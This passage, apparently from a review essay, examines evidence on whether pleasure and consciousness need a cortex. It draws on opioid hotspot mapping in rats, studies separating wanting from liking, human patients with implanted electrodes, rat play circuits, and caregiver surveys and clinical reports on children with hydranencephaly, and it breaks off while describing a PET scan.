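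Five years earlier, experiments with morphine had led Berridge's group to place the site at the back of the shell, which is now considered a "coldspot" where opioid drugs reduce liking. Castro and Berridge (2014), in *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell*, separately mapped the effects of activating the three main types of opioid receptor. Activating any of the three raised liking at the front and lowered it at the back. The later maps are more detailed and agree with one another, but the earlier reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact borders.

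The **ventral pallidum** lies just behind the accumbens and receives much of its output. Its hotspot takes up the rear, outer half. Opioids acting there increase liking, and so does orexin, a chemical messenger that the hypothalamus produces.

The **parabrachial nucleus** is much lower down, in the pons. Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that includes diazepam (Valium), can increase liking there. Berridge found the first clue in 1988, when a benzodiazepine increased positive reactions to sweet tastes even in decerebrate rats. In intact rats, a very low dose increased both eating and liking when delivered to the fluid-filled space in the hindbrain, but it had no effect in the equivalent spaces of the forebrain. Anna Söderpalm and Berridge then tested injections at several places in the brainstem and found that only those into the parabrachial nucleus increased liking.

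Among the hotspot experiments, the one on decerebrate rats bears most directly on whether pleasure reactions need a cortex. It shows that a brainstem without input from the brain regions above it can produce a stronger or weaker positive reaction to the same sugar, and that a drug can strengthen the reaction.

In March 2026, Murata and Berridge reported a fourth site below the cortex, in the **olfactory tubercle**, a part of the striatum that receives signals about smell. Injections there of DAMGO, orexin or muscimol (a drug that quiets nerve cells) each raised liking reactions to between 173 and 198 percent of the level in the same rats after a dummy injection. DAMGO clearly changed nerve cell activity only within a region of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Injected a short distance to the side, it cut liking reactions to 61 percent.

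Murata and Berridge also watched the rats after each injection but before any sugar arrived, and saw no liking reactions. The drug only strengthened a reaction that a taste had already started, and brainstem circuits were needed to carry it out. This counts against the idea that these small sites produce pleasure by themselves.

Hotspots may also work as a group. When Murata and Berridge put DAMGO into the tubercle, Fos rose in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. They see this as evidence that the hotspots act together as a network. But they compared 22 regions in two groups of six rats, and neither increase remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, which weakens the evidence. An increase in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region important for wanting, remained significant after the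 correction.

### What happens when the ventral pallidum is destroyed

Berridge calls a site a "sufficient cause" of liking if activating it increases liking reactions in an otherwise normal brain. This is a weaker sense of sufficiency than being able to produce those reactions alone, because the rest of the brain can contribute. The site might also play no part in liking under ordinary conditions. Damaging the site shows whether normal liking depends on it.

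Howard Cromwell and Berridge used a toxin to kill nerve cells in the ventral pallidum of rats. For weeks afterwards, the rats made no positive reactions to sweet tastes and reacted to sugar as if it were bitter. Researchers had seen a similar change in older experiments and attributed it to damage in the neighbouring lateral hypothalamus, but those lesions had also damaged the ventral pallidum. *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, a short report from January 2026, cites later studies in which temporarily silencing the rear of the ventral pallidum with drugs also abolished liking and increased disgust. Because the silencing was temporary, the effect is less likely to come from slow changes elsewhere in the brain after an injury.

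In *Dissociable Mesocorticolimbic Contributions to Pleasure and Motivation*, a dissertation from Berridge's laboratory, Morales (2024) used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen nerve cells respond to light. She targeted cells that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. In the rear of the ventral pallidum, exciting these cells increased liking reactions and inhibiting them reduced liking. Because the site can both increase and reduce liking reactions, it is a much better candidate for a normal cause of them than a site that responds only to an injected drug.

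Damage to the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, also reduces liking. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that rats with this damage made fewer tongue protrusions at every sugar concentration but showed no more disgust than other rats. The ventral pallidum still stands out because its loss makes animals react to good tastes with disgust.

Rats reject sugar after losing only the ventral pallidum, yet decerebrate rats accept it, even though their brainstem has no connection with the ventral pallidum. The most plausible explanation is that the ventral pallidum suppresses another forebrain region that drives rejection. Without the ventral pallidum, that region makes the brainstem reject everything, but the brainstem accepts sugar again if the entire forebrain is cut off. The thalamic rats fit this explanation because they had lost all of the basal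 ganglia, including the ventral pallidum, but kept the thalamus and hypothalamus. Sprague found a similar pattern in cats, where a second injury undid part of the harm from the first.

If this is right, the ventral pallidum is necessary for liking reactions only in a brain that has the rest of its forebrain. It also shouldn't be thought of as a pleasure centre. In the 2026 report on mice, bitter tastes activated its rear part too, and there are several kinds of nerve cell there, which may do different things.

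### Hotspots in the cortex

Some hotspots are in the cortex itself. In 2017 Daniel Castro and Berridge found that opioids and orexin also increase liking for sugar at two places in the rat's cortex, one towards the front of the orbitofrontal cortex and the other at the back of the insula, a region that processes taste. The same drugs reduce liking in a strip between the two.

Drugs might produce such effects in ways that have little to do with how the cortex normally works, so Morales repeated the test using light to excite nerve cells. Exciting cells in either hotspot increased liking. She also found a hotspot in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, where stimulation nearly doubled liking reactions. Morales and Berridge (2026) confirmed that stimulating the strip between the orbitofrontal and insular hotspots suppresses liking.

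In 2003, by contrast, Berridge had found little evidence that the cortex could cause liking. He thought activity in the orbitofrontal cortex might mostly register pleasures that arise elsewhere. The newer experiments show that the cortex can affect liking reactions in an intact rat, but they don't show that the reactions need it. The orbitofrontal cortex sends dense connections to the nucleus accumbens, and the orbitofrontal hotspot might act through them.

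Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. According to Berridge, people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the adjoining area more often become euphoric and impulsive than joyless. Surgeons have sometimes removed part of the cingulate cortex to relieve severe pain, and he knows of no strong evidence that this takes away basic pleasures. Rats with cingulate damage approach rewards as readily as other rats do.

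By contrast, Edmund Rolls, who has spent decades recording from nerve cells in monkeys, calls the orbitofrontal cortex the key region for emotion in humans and other primates, and holds that it represents how rewarding a taste or a touch is (Rolls, 2025, *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*). In monkeys, nerve cells there fire less to a food once the animal has eaten its fill of it.

The disagreement is partly about species, since almost all of the work on hotspots used rats, and partly about how to define emotion. Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce, and a reward as anything an animal will work for. By that definition, a region that tracks the value of food is involved in emotion, even if damage to it would not change the animal's facial reaction to sugar. Berridge thinks that this definition conflates wanting a reward with liking it, and that the brain handles the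 two separately.

### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats worked to send electric current into their own brains through electrodes in the septal area and the lateral hypothalamus. The rats quickly learned whatever response switched the current on, and returned to places where they had received it. Olds called the sites "pleasure centers", which seemed a natural inference because an animal that works hard for something presumably enjoys it.

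Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this inference in 1991. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus often makes a rat eat, and one explanation was that the current made food taste better. They switched on the current while rats tasted sugar and counted the reactions. Liking reactions did not increase, even in rats that ate avidly under stimulation, and if anything the rats showed more disgust.

Rats that have lost up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum still react normally to sugar and quinine. Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting, making rewards and the cues that predict them attractive and hard to ignore, but adds nothing to the pleasure of getting the rewards.

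In Morales's experiments, brain stimulation sometimes made rats want things more without increasing their liking reactions. When she excited GABA-releasing cells in the front of the ventral pallidum, the rats showed fewer liking reactions to sugar but worked harder for tasty rewards. A few even sought out a rod that gave them painful shocks. In another experiment, she let rats choose between sugar and an intravenous opioid, and paired one of the two with stimulation of the central amygdala. The rats pursued whichever reward she had paired with the stimulation and ignored the other, but the stimulation did not make them like sweet tastes more.

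These results weaken any argument for pleasure that relies on an animal working for a reward. Huston and Borbély's thalamic rats, for instance, may have kept only a mechanism for wanting. Wanting and liking usually go together in healthy animals, so effort is still some evidence of liking in them, but it is weak evidence on its own in an animal with a damaged brain or an implanted electrode.

### People with electrodes in their brains

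Unlike rats, people can say what the current feels like. From the 1950s onwards, some doctors implanted electrodes in patients with severe pain or psychiatric illness, at sites that correspond closely to those in the rat experiments. Some patients pressed the button that delivered the current thousands of times. Berridge reviewed the published accounts to see whether these patients had described pleasure.

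The most famous patient was a young man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath called B-19. Heath treated him for depression, delusions, suicidal thoughts and epilepsy, and also, as doctors then sometimes did, for being gay. In three sessions, B-19 electrically stimulated himself 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested whenever anyone took the device away. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. It also aroused him sexually and gave him a strong urge to masturbate, but it never brought him to orgasm unless he also masturbated or had sex. Heath's account records no exclamation of delight from him.

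In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. At home she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. In the clinic, the current gave her erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, but no orgasm. It also made her extremely thirsty and left her with an irresistible urge to turn it up.

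Berridge concludes that in both cases the current may have produced wanting with little or no pleasure, making sex, drink or the button itself intensely attractive but no more enjoyable. His reading explains why the woman asked her family to take away something she could not stop using, a request that would be hard to understand if it had given her pure pleasure.

The records do not rule out pleasure, however. Heath's patients often told him that they felt good, and he pointed out that most people would struggle to say much more about a pleasant feeling. Berridge replies that a person who suddenly found the whole world more attractive might also say "I feel good". That is possible, but it is a conjecture, and he admits that little follows from such unclear reports. He claims only that the published cases don't show an electrode causing intense pleasure, not that one never could. Since these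 patients had a cortex, even an undisputed report of bliss would not show whether the subcortex could have produced it without the cortex.

### Play and tickling

Play could reveal a different kind of pleasure from taste. Young rats make short chirps at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play and when an experimenter tickles them. Panksepp compared these calls to laughter and argued that they come from an ancient brain system for joy.

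Berridge is more cautious, with good reason. Rats also make 50-kilohertz calls when one rat invades another's territory and a fight may follow. They make them just before a reward they have learned to expect as well, which would fit wanting at least as well as liking. No one has checked the calls against human reports as Grill and his colleagues did with gaping, so chirping is weaker evidence of pleasure than paw licking.

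Because decorticate rats still play, Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues, in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray* (2023), looked for a mechanism in the midbrain. They recorded from nerve cells in the periaqueductal gray while young rats played and while an experimenter tickled them. Cells in its side columns responded strongly to both, but less when the surroundings made the rats anxious. Silencing the periaqueductal gray with drugs disrupted play and made the rats less ticklish, as did switching off only the side columns with light.

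The periaqueductal gray also helps to produce vocal calls, so silencing it could stop a rat from chirping without changing how it feels about being tickled. But that would not explain why the rats played less. The effect of anxiety also suggests that the response is more than a simple reflex to touch, which should not depend much on whether the rat feels safe. Together with the work on decorticate rats and on the parafascicular area of the thalamus, the study is strong evidence that the core of the play circuit lies below the cortex.

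It is less clear whether play and sugar use the same pleasure system. The taste experiments point to the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the parabrachial nucleus, while the play experiments point to the thalamus and the midbrain. Berridge suspects that food, sex and drugs share at least some circuitry for liking, but in 2003 he left open whether social joy uses it too.

### From liking to enjoyment

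Berridge believes that liking can occur without conscious enjoyment, even in people, and that it becomes conscious pleasure only when it engages further brain systems. He describes one possible route, from the nucleus accumbens through the ventral pallidum and the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex.

In a decorticate rat, the area where that route ends has been removed. Panksepp did not think this mattered, because he counted a circuit as emotional only if it could generate feelings, and he located such circuits deep in the brain.

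## What do children born without cerebral hemispheres do and seem to feel?

Steiner's newborns showed that a human brainstem can produce a pleased expression without a working cortex, but a reaction to taste lasts only seconds. Children with hydranencephaly can live for years, long enough for their caregivers to learn what makes them smile, laugh or cry. The main evidence about what they might feel comes from neurological examinations of four children at home, a week that Merker spent with five families, and a survey of 108 caregivers.

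### The condition and its course

According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the common cause of hydranencephaly is a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, which supply most of the cerebral hemispheres. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes how Myers tested this cause in monkeys. He tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetuses at different stages of pregnancy, returned them to the womb and let them reach full term. They had hydranencephaly, and the damage was worse when he operated earlier in pregnancy.

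Clinicians disagree about how much of the forebrain usually survives. StatPearls lists the basal ganglia among the preserved parts, whereas *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report on anaesthesia, reports that often only the brainstem and thalamus remain. The difference could affect pleasure, since the basal ganglia include the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, which strongly influence liking reactions in rats. Two children with the same diagnosis may therefore have lost different structures involved in liking, as well as different amounts of cortex.

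Doctors can also confuse hydranencephaly with severe hydrocephalus, which Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Hydranencephaly* as one of the main alternative diagnoses. In hydrocephalus, fluid presses the cortex against the skull but doesn't destroy it, so a child with hydrocephalus who laughs is no evidence that laughter, let alone joy, is possible without a cortex. McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000) warn in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly* that some of the long-lived patients in earlier reports may have had hydrocephalus or another condition that resembles hydranencephaly.

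A baby with hydranencephaly often looks healthy. Brain & Life's *Hydranencephaly* explains that the head may be of normal size and that the baby may suck, swallow, cry and move its limbs as expected. After a few weeks it usually becomes irritable and its muscles stiffen. Seizures may start after some months, and fluid may build up in the brain. Some parents learn the diagnosis only when their child fails to reach the usual milestones.

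The first year is often dangerous. Merker writes that all these infants develop movement problems such as spasticity and cerebral palsy. Many also have seizures, trouble regulating their temperature, or lung disease from inhaling food or stomach contents. Doctors see the children mostly during this period, which Merker thinks gives them too bleak an impression. A child's condition tends to stabilise with medication, good care and, where needed, a shunt (an implanted tube that drains excess fluid).

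Estimates of survival differ widely. The standard prognosis, given by BrainFacts, is that many children die before their first birthday and a few live for several years or more. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, reject the belief that these children live only days or weeks. Barb Aleman, who founded an internet support group for their families, collected dates of birth and death for 357 people with the diagnosis, born between 1979 and 2011. Roughly the same small fraction died in each age bracket. The oldest was 35 and still alive when the paper went to press.

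These figures show that survival into adulthood is not a freak event, but they are much less reliable for the first months of life. The curve probably undercounts early deaths, because parents whose baby dies within days have less reason to join a support group, and parents whose baby died in 1980 had no such group to join. Aleman and Merker's conclusion that families should expect these children to live "as a matter of course" therefore goes further than their data allow, at least for newborns.

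### Four children and five families

Doctors commonly assumed for a long time that children with hydranencephaly were awake but unaware. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* (1994), a report by a task force of several medical societies, lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system among the causes of the vegetative state. Aleman and Merker complain that the task force named hydranencephaly as an example without offering evidence. If doctors infer unawareness from a missing cortex, a diagnosis of vegetative state can't be evidence that awareness needs one.

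The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues examined four children in person, at home, and concluded that all four were conscious (Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne 1999, *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*). Their subtitle calls the "developmental vegetative state" a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could be one because a child whom everyone considers unaware is likely to get less company and play, and so has less to respond to.

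According to Merker's summary, the four children met the criteria for consciousness used in an ordinary neurological examination. Examiners look for behaviour that goes beyond reflexes, such as turning towards a particular person. This is the strongest of the three sources because clinicians saw the children in person and knew what to look for. If they were right about even one child, hydranencephaly does not always leave a child in a vegetative state. But four cases are too few to show how common such responsiveness is, and a neurologist cannot observe a child's feelings any more directly than a parent can.

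Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers in February 2003, read more than 26,000 of their messages and saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations or incidents. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, who had gathered to visit Disney World, and recorded four hours of video of the children. They were between ten months and five years old. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that they were missing roughly 80 percent of their brains.

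The children he met were often alert. They reacted most readily to sounds, and sometimes to striking sights. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they disliked something. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys, tunes or videos. Despite severe disability, some took the initiative, for example by kicking trinkets hanging in a frame to make a noise, or by working a switch that started a toy. They looked pleased or excited when they did this.

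Merker also describes play that ordinary parents would recognise, in which a familiar adult could lead a child step by step from smiling to giggling, and then to laughter and great excitement. A reflex to a single touch or sound would not normally build up like this. The child's response seems to depend on what came just before and on who is playing, much as a young rat's response to tickling depends on whether it feels safe.

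However, the evidence from that week has obvious weaknesses. Merker already had a theory that predicted what he saw, and he doesn't report having the videos scored by people who didn't know the theory. He saved only the messages he found revealing, so they can't show how often children failed to respond. One of his photographs shows a three-year-old girl reacting as her baby brother lies in her arms. Her parents are watching her attentively and helping to hold the baby, so she could be responding to the baby, to them or to the general excitement.

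Later writers have relied heavily on these few observations, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, for example, repeats Merker's account of the four children Shewmon described and the five families Merker observed himself.

### What 108 caregivers reported

The survey covers many more children but relies on what their caregivers remembered and believed. Aleman ran it online between March 2006 and May 2007. She recruited 108 volunteer caregivers through her support group and a related website, which together served about 200 families, mostly in the United States. Most of the 408 questions dealt with practical matters such as health and equipment, and 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious. Twenty-nine of the children had died, so their caregivers answered from memory.

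These are the answers that bear most closely on pleasure and displeasure:

| Question about the child | Number who answered | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 92 | 96% | 4% |
| Cries? | 99 | 91% | 9% |
| Smiles? | 95 | 89% | 11% |
| Takes more comfort from one person than another? | 96 | 89% | 11% |
| Recognises certain voices? | 91 | 88% | 12% |
| Has a favourite activity? | 94 | 61% | 39% |
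| Is ticklish? | 93 | 56% | 44% |
| Has a favourite toy? | 92 | 43% | 57% |
| Shows signs of "wanting more" during play? | 91 | 34% | 66% |
| Gets more and more excited as play builds up? | 87 | 31% | 69% |

In answer to a separate question about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", while two said they couldn't tell. Their confidence is striking, since most caregivers said their child uses no meaningful words. It may come from years of close attention, or from how naturally people read a mood into a smiling face.

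In their written answers, caregivers described the behavior they were relying on. Across 21 questions about how a child showed something, they mentioned smiling 199 times, crying 195 times and laughing 86 times. One wrote that a boy "laughs out loud for his mom" and searches with his eyes for his teacher. Another described a child who relaxed after coming home, looked around the room and smiled. These details are more useful than a bare "yes" because they connect the behavior to a particular person or place.

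Some other reactions are weaker evidence. When caregivers described their child's further responses to sound, about half mentioned startling, often at a sudden or loud noise. A startle is a fast reflex and isn't enough on its own to call a patient conscious. Telling voices apart is harder to explain as a reflex, since the child has to respond to who is speaking as well as to how loud the voice is.

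Caregivers in the survey also reported less lively play than Merker described in 2007. He wrote as though play that builds up to laughter were characteristic of the children, although he noted that their behaviour varied. Fewer than a third of the caregivers had managed to build up such a sequence, and only 16 percent said that their child took turns in play. The simplest explanation is that the five families had unusually responsive children, or that Merker remembered the liveliest moments best. Either way, smiling seems to be typical of children with this condition, while only a minority seem to engage in play that builds to great excitement.

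A minority of the children could still show what is possible without a cortex. But Aleman and Merker had no details of each child's brain damage, so they couldn't check whether the most playful children had the most cortex left.

Low numbers for "wanting more" are also hard to interpret, because a child who can barely control her limbs has few ways to ask for more. The numbers therefore don't show that these children like things without wanting them, in the terms of Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting. Only 26 percent of caregivers said that their child reached for objects, but two thirds said that their child could get attention, nearly always by voice. One described a boy who squealed from the living room until somebody came from the kitchen to talk to him, which looks very much like wanting company.

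### Did the caregivers see what they hoped to see?

Aleman and Merker's respondents often gave answers that parents would rather not give, which the two researchers cite in reply to the concern that loving parents may see recognition in a chance turn of the head. Although nearly all respondents believed that the child felt pain, 91 percent said they had never seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt. Eighty-seven percent had never seen the child peer around an obstacle, and 74 percent said that the child gave no hugs or kisses.

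Of the caregivers who answered, 93 percent said that their child could hear, but only 31 percent gave a plain "yes" when asked whether the child could see. Clinical studies have also found that hearing is usually preserved and vision is often poor. Aleman and Merker doubt that caregivers would have known the neurological reasons for this difference.

All this makes it unlikely that caregivers simply said yes to everything flattering, but it doesn't show that they judged feelings accurately. Rubbing a sore knee and peering around a chair are visible actions that many of these children are physically unable to perform. A parent who says their child doesn't do these things may still be too generous on questions that call for interpretation, such as whether the child is aware or knows the family. Parents could also have learned about their child's poor vision from a doctor without knowing anything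 about its cause.

The argument also does not rule out selection bias. Caregivers volunteered from a support group, and about half of the families in the two forums are missing from the results. Those with a responsive child may have been more willing to answer 408 questions. Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think the sample is unrepresentative, but their recruitment method is a reason to think so.

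Some caregivers also had strong views on the scientific dispute. In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini published a letter from a computer engineer who had raised her grandchild with hydranencephaly to the age of four. She had read his reply to Merker's 2007 paper and appreciated some of its distinctions, but told him that he had "ignored reality". She had watched a child with the condition daily for years, as few scientists have, but she also had a great deal at stake in the answer. A survey of people in her position can't separate the effect of close observation from the effect of having such a stake.

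In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could play recordings of a parent's voice and a stranger's voice to each child at home, film the child's face, and ask people who can't hear the recordings to judge whether the child looks pleased. If the judges rated the child happier during the parent's voice, parental hope could not explain the difference. Aleman and Merker wrote in 2014 that nobody had systematically observed these children over the long term.

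### Checking the composite portrait

Aleman and Merker used the answers to describe a typical child with hydranencephaly. If "yes" and "no" answers to a question differed by at least 75 percentage points, they had high confidence that the result was typical of the condition. A gap of 50 to 75 points gave them fair confidence, and a gap of 25 to 50 points gave them low confidence. The description was supposed to include only results with high or fair confidence.

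At several points it departs from this rule:

| Behaviour | Yes / no | What the rule implies | What the portrait includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other reactions" to conspicuous visual objects or events | 24% / 76% | The typical child lacks them | The child reacts to conspicuous visual objects |
| Responds selectively to own name | 66% / 34% | Too uncertain to include | The child does this |
| Reaches for objects spontaneously | 22% / 78% | The typical child does not | No conclusion, because the gap is supposedly too small |
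| Has a yes/no response | 15% / 85% | The typical child does not | No conclusion, for the same reason |
| Takes turns in play | 16% / 84% | The typical child does not | No conclusion, for the same reason |

Awkward wording may partly explain the answers to the item on visual reactions. It asked about "other reactions" after questions about turning the head and eyes towards objects, so a caregiver who answered "no" may have meant that the child did nothing beyond turning. But the answers about turning don't support the claim either. Only 66 percent said that the child turned its head to or from visual objects and 51 percent its eyes, and neither majority is large enough under the rule. The survey does support a reaction to room lights going on or off, which 77 percent reported.

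Responding to their own name would be an impressive ability for these children, since it requires learning that one sound is special. Two thirds of the caregivers reported it, so it may well be real in many children, but by Aleman and Merker's own standard it doesn't belong in a description of the typical child.

All five departures make the child seem more capable than the rule allows. But Aleman and Merker also wrote that the child doesn't understand spoken language, though they admitted that the majority behind that statement was too small.

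Smiling, crying, reacting to pain, recognising voices and distinguishing family from strangers are the behaviours that matter most for pleasure, and all of them comfortably meet the rule. The corrected description is of a child who reacts emotionally to familiar people but doesn't reach for things, answer yes or no, or take turns. Aleman and Merker argue that such a child can't be in a vegetative state, and that argument still largely holds after the corrections, provided the caregivers observed accurately.

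### A woman who showed no definite awareness

Not every clinician who examined someone with hydranencephaly saw signs of consciousness. Bae, Jang and Park (2008), in *Prolonged survival to adulthood of an individual with hydranencephaly*, describe a 22-year-old woman in South Korea who had lived in public hospitals and nursing homes since her parents abandoned her as a newborn. She opened her eyes in response to sound and pain but didn't follow moving objects with them, and the doctors found no definite awareness of her surroundings and no meaningful action. Her electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, was flat.

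Aleman and Merker accept that she fits the picture of a vegetative state, and point to her life in institutions. They suggest that constant affection and stimulation may be necessary for these children to develop, or at least display, their abilities. Strangers can also make a child withdraw. Of 75 written answers about how children distinguish familiar people from strangers, 60 percent described inhibition, avoidance or distress. One child kept very still and looked down when a stranger spoke to him. A doctor who meets such a child for the first time in a clinic could easily underestimate what the child can do.

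This reply is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any negative result, because a response at home counts as evidence of consciousness while a lack of response in a clinic is attributed to the setting. The reply also combines two possibilities, that a neglected child has feelings nobody sees and that the child never developed the abilities. Examining the same children at home and in a clinic would test whether strangers suppress their responses. The effect of long neglect is harder to test, because nobody could ethically assign a child to it.

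Bae's report suggests another explanation. The woman's brainstem may have been working poorly, even though it was visible on the scan. She had no gag reflex, her eyes didn't move spontaneously and her pupils barely reacted to light, all of which the brainstem controls. Her head measured 70.5 centimetres around, compared with the usual 55 or so for a woman, which suggests that fluid had built up under pressure. The report mentions no shunt to drain it. If her brainstem was damaged, her case is only weak evidence against the view that a healthy brainstem can support feeling.

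The flat EEG is even less informative. McAbee and colleagues found that people with hydranencephaly can survive for years with flat recordings. A scalp EEG mainly picks up activity in the cortex, so a missing cortex would produce a flat recording whether or not the brainstem was active.

Bae's paper also contradicts itself on some details. The text describes her muscles as spastic, but a caption calls them completely flaccid. The text says that part of the lower frontal lobe survived, while a caption identifies a remnant at the back of the brain. These contradictions don't change the main finding that she seemed unaware, but they make it hard to link her condition to a precise pattern of damage.

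### Absence seizures

Merker also argues from moments when a child stops responding. In absence epilepsy, a person suddenly stares blankly and becomes unresponsive, often for only a few seconds, then carries on with no memory of the gap. Some of these seizures involve little besides a lapse of consciousness. Parents of children with hydranencephaly describe what look like the same episodes. Merker's account includes one expression for them, that the child "is off talking with the angels".

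In the survey, 60 percent of 101 caregivers said that their child had such absences, which lasted from seconds to minutes. Of the 61 who were asked about the end of an episode, 53 found it easy to tell when the child was "back". The child might blink, look around, go back to playing or start laughing. Aleman and Merker argue that the child must have been returning to consciousness, since it was awake throughout.

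The argument has some force because it compares a child with itself. During an absence the child's eyes are open and its body is awake, as in a vegetative state. If caregivers can reliably tell an absence from the child's ordinary behaviour, the ordinary behaviour involves more than being awake.

But observers can see only that the child becomes responsive again when an episode ends. An unconscious system that normally reacted to voices could also stop reacting for ten seconds and then start again. The conclusion that consciousness returned assumes that the child is conscious when responsive, which is the point in dispute.

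The episodes may also not be absence seizures. A blank stare can come from tiredness, medication or another kind of epilepsy, and Aleman and Merker acknowledge that nobody had yet studied the absences physiologically in these children. Diagnosis would be difficult because the typical EEG pattern of absence epilepsy, about three spikes and waves a second, appears across both hemispheres, and these children have lost most of theirs. An EEG might still detect other seizure activity, since a 1974 report describes seizures on the EEG of a person with hydranencephaly who had no cortical tissue.

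To confirm the argument, researchers would need to film the children during many episodes while recording their EEG. Someone whose voice the child knows could call to the child at set intervals. Observers who hadn't seen the EEG would judge from the film when the child stopped and resumed responding. The diagnosis would be much more secure if these moments coincided with abnormal electrical activity and a drug that suppresses absence seizures also reduced the episodes.

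Such a result would show that a seizure can interrupt these children's responsiveness much as it does in other people with epilepsy. Doctors can ask an older patient who can talk what they remember of the seizure, and a gap in memory supports the conclusion that experience stopped. Children with hydranencephaly can't describe what they remember, so doctors can't learn from them whether there was any experience to interrupt.

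## Could leftover cortex or early rewiring explain the children's behaviour?

Most children with hydranencephaly have some cortex left. If that cortex makes them laugh, their laughter is no evidence that pleasure can arise below the cortex. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, argue that the remaining cortex probably functions, and that a brain injured so early can adapt in ways an adult brain cannot. They were responding to the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who describes the children as "born without a cortex" and uses them as evidence that consciousness doesn't need one.

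### Which parts survive

Two pairs of arteries carry blood to the brain. The internal carotids branch into the anterior and middle cerebral arteries, which feed most of the frontal and parietal lobes and the upper part of the temporal lobe, where the auditory cortex lies. The vertebral arteries feed the brainstem and cerebellum, and usually the posterior cerebral arteries, which run to the occipital lobe and the underside of the temporal lobe. If both carotids fail, the front and sides of the hemispheres die, but the brainstem and the back of the brain keep their blood supply. *A forensic case of hydranencephaly in a preterm neonate* describes this pattern on scans.

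Which pieces of cortex survive also seems to depend on how far the arteries had developed when the carotids closed. Cecchetto, Milanese and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at the Missing Brain*, conclude that this closure usually happens between the eighth and twelfth weeks of pregnancy. Two of their four cases were fetuses that already had the condition in the twelfth week. Around this time, the posterior cerebral arteries are starting to supply the back of the brain.

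Some children also keep cortex along the midline, where the two hemispheres face each other, and this strip can extend into the frontal lobe. The survival of the front part is harder to explain because the anterior cerebral artery normally supplies it. Perhaps the blockage was incomplete, or branches of the posterior arteries reached far enough forward to keep the tissue alive.

Cecchetto's group also collected 76 patients from 37 publications. Pavone and colleagues summarise the results and list the surviving lobes in 22 cases. Of these, 19 had some occipital cortex, 12 had some frontal, six had some temporal and two had some parietal. The list doesn't give the size of the remnants or show how many of the 76 patients had no cortex at all.

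The carotid explanation is not certain either. Some autopsies found normal carotid arteries. Cecchetto's group suggests that these had reopened after the damage, which is possible but makes the explanation hard to disprove.

Fisher, Shannon and colleagues (2026), in *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences*, examined 46 fetuses with brain damage from a lack of blood or oxygen. Three had hydranencephaly, and their injuries combined features of two other patterns, one of which involves damage to the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem. Most of the 46 pregnancies ended in termination or fetal death, so these fetuses may have been more severely injured than children who live for years. Still, the finding is a reason to check the brainstem before attributing a child's unresponsiveness to the missing cortex.

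### Does the surviving cortex work?

Ing and colleagues reason that the back of the brain never lost its blood supply, while a lack of blood destroyed the rest of the hemispheres. They therefore see "no good reason" why the cortex at the back should not function.

Merker gives two reasons why the leftover cortex may not work. Damage to the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, may have cut it off from the thalamus, and he says such damage often interrupts the fibres that carry visual signals. Under a microscope, remnants also sometimes show scar tissue or other abnormalities that indicate a loss of function. But he doesn't say how often either problem occurs, and Ing and colleagues don't say how many remnants are healthy.

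Researchers can test the connection by repeatedly flashing a light or playing a click and averaging the electrical response at the scalp. Sounds often produce normal brainstem responses in these children, as Pavone and colleagues found when they tested the right ear of a three-year-old. Flashes typically produce no response from the visual cortex, even though the occipital lobe is the part most likely to survive.

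Ing and colleagues reply that the fibres carrying visual signals to the occipital lobe pass through the parietal and temporal lobes, where a carotid blockage would destroy them. The occipital cortex could therefore be healthy but receive no signal. This is a fair explanation of the missing response, but by offering it they largely concede Merker's point about disconnection. A remnant that gets no signals from the eyes could contribute to the child's behaviour only by doing something other than normal vision. It might do so through other connections, but Ing and colleagues don't identify any.

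A standard EEG is unlikely to settle the matter. Ing and colleagues think that would take the extremely sensitive recordings doctors use to assess brain death, which these children don't usually receive.

Their most direct evidence is one PET scan, which Short and Kardan (2014) describe in *18F-FDG PET/CT in a 16-year-old patient with hydranencephaly*. The boy had been treated for salivary gland cancer, and the scan was part of his follow-up. The scan used a radioactive form of glucose, which collects in tissue that is using energy.

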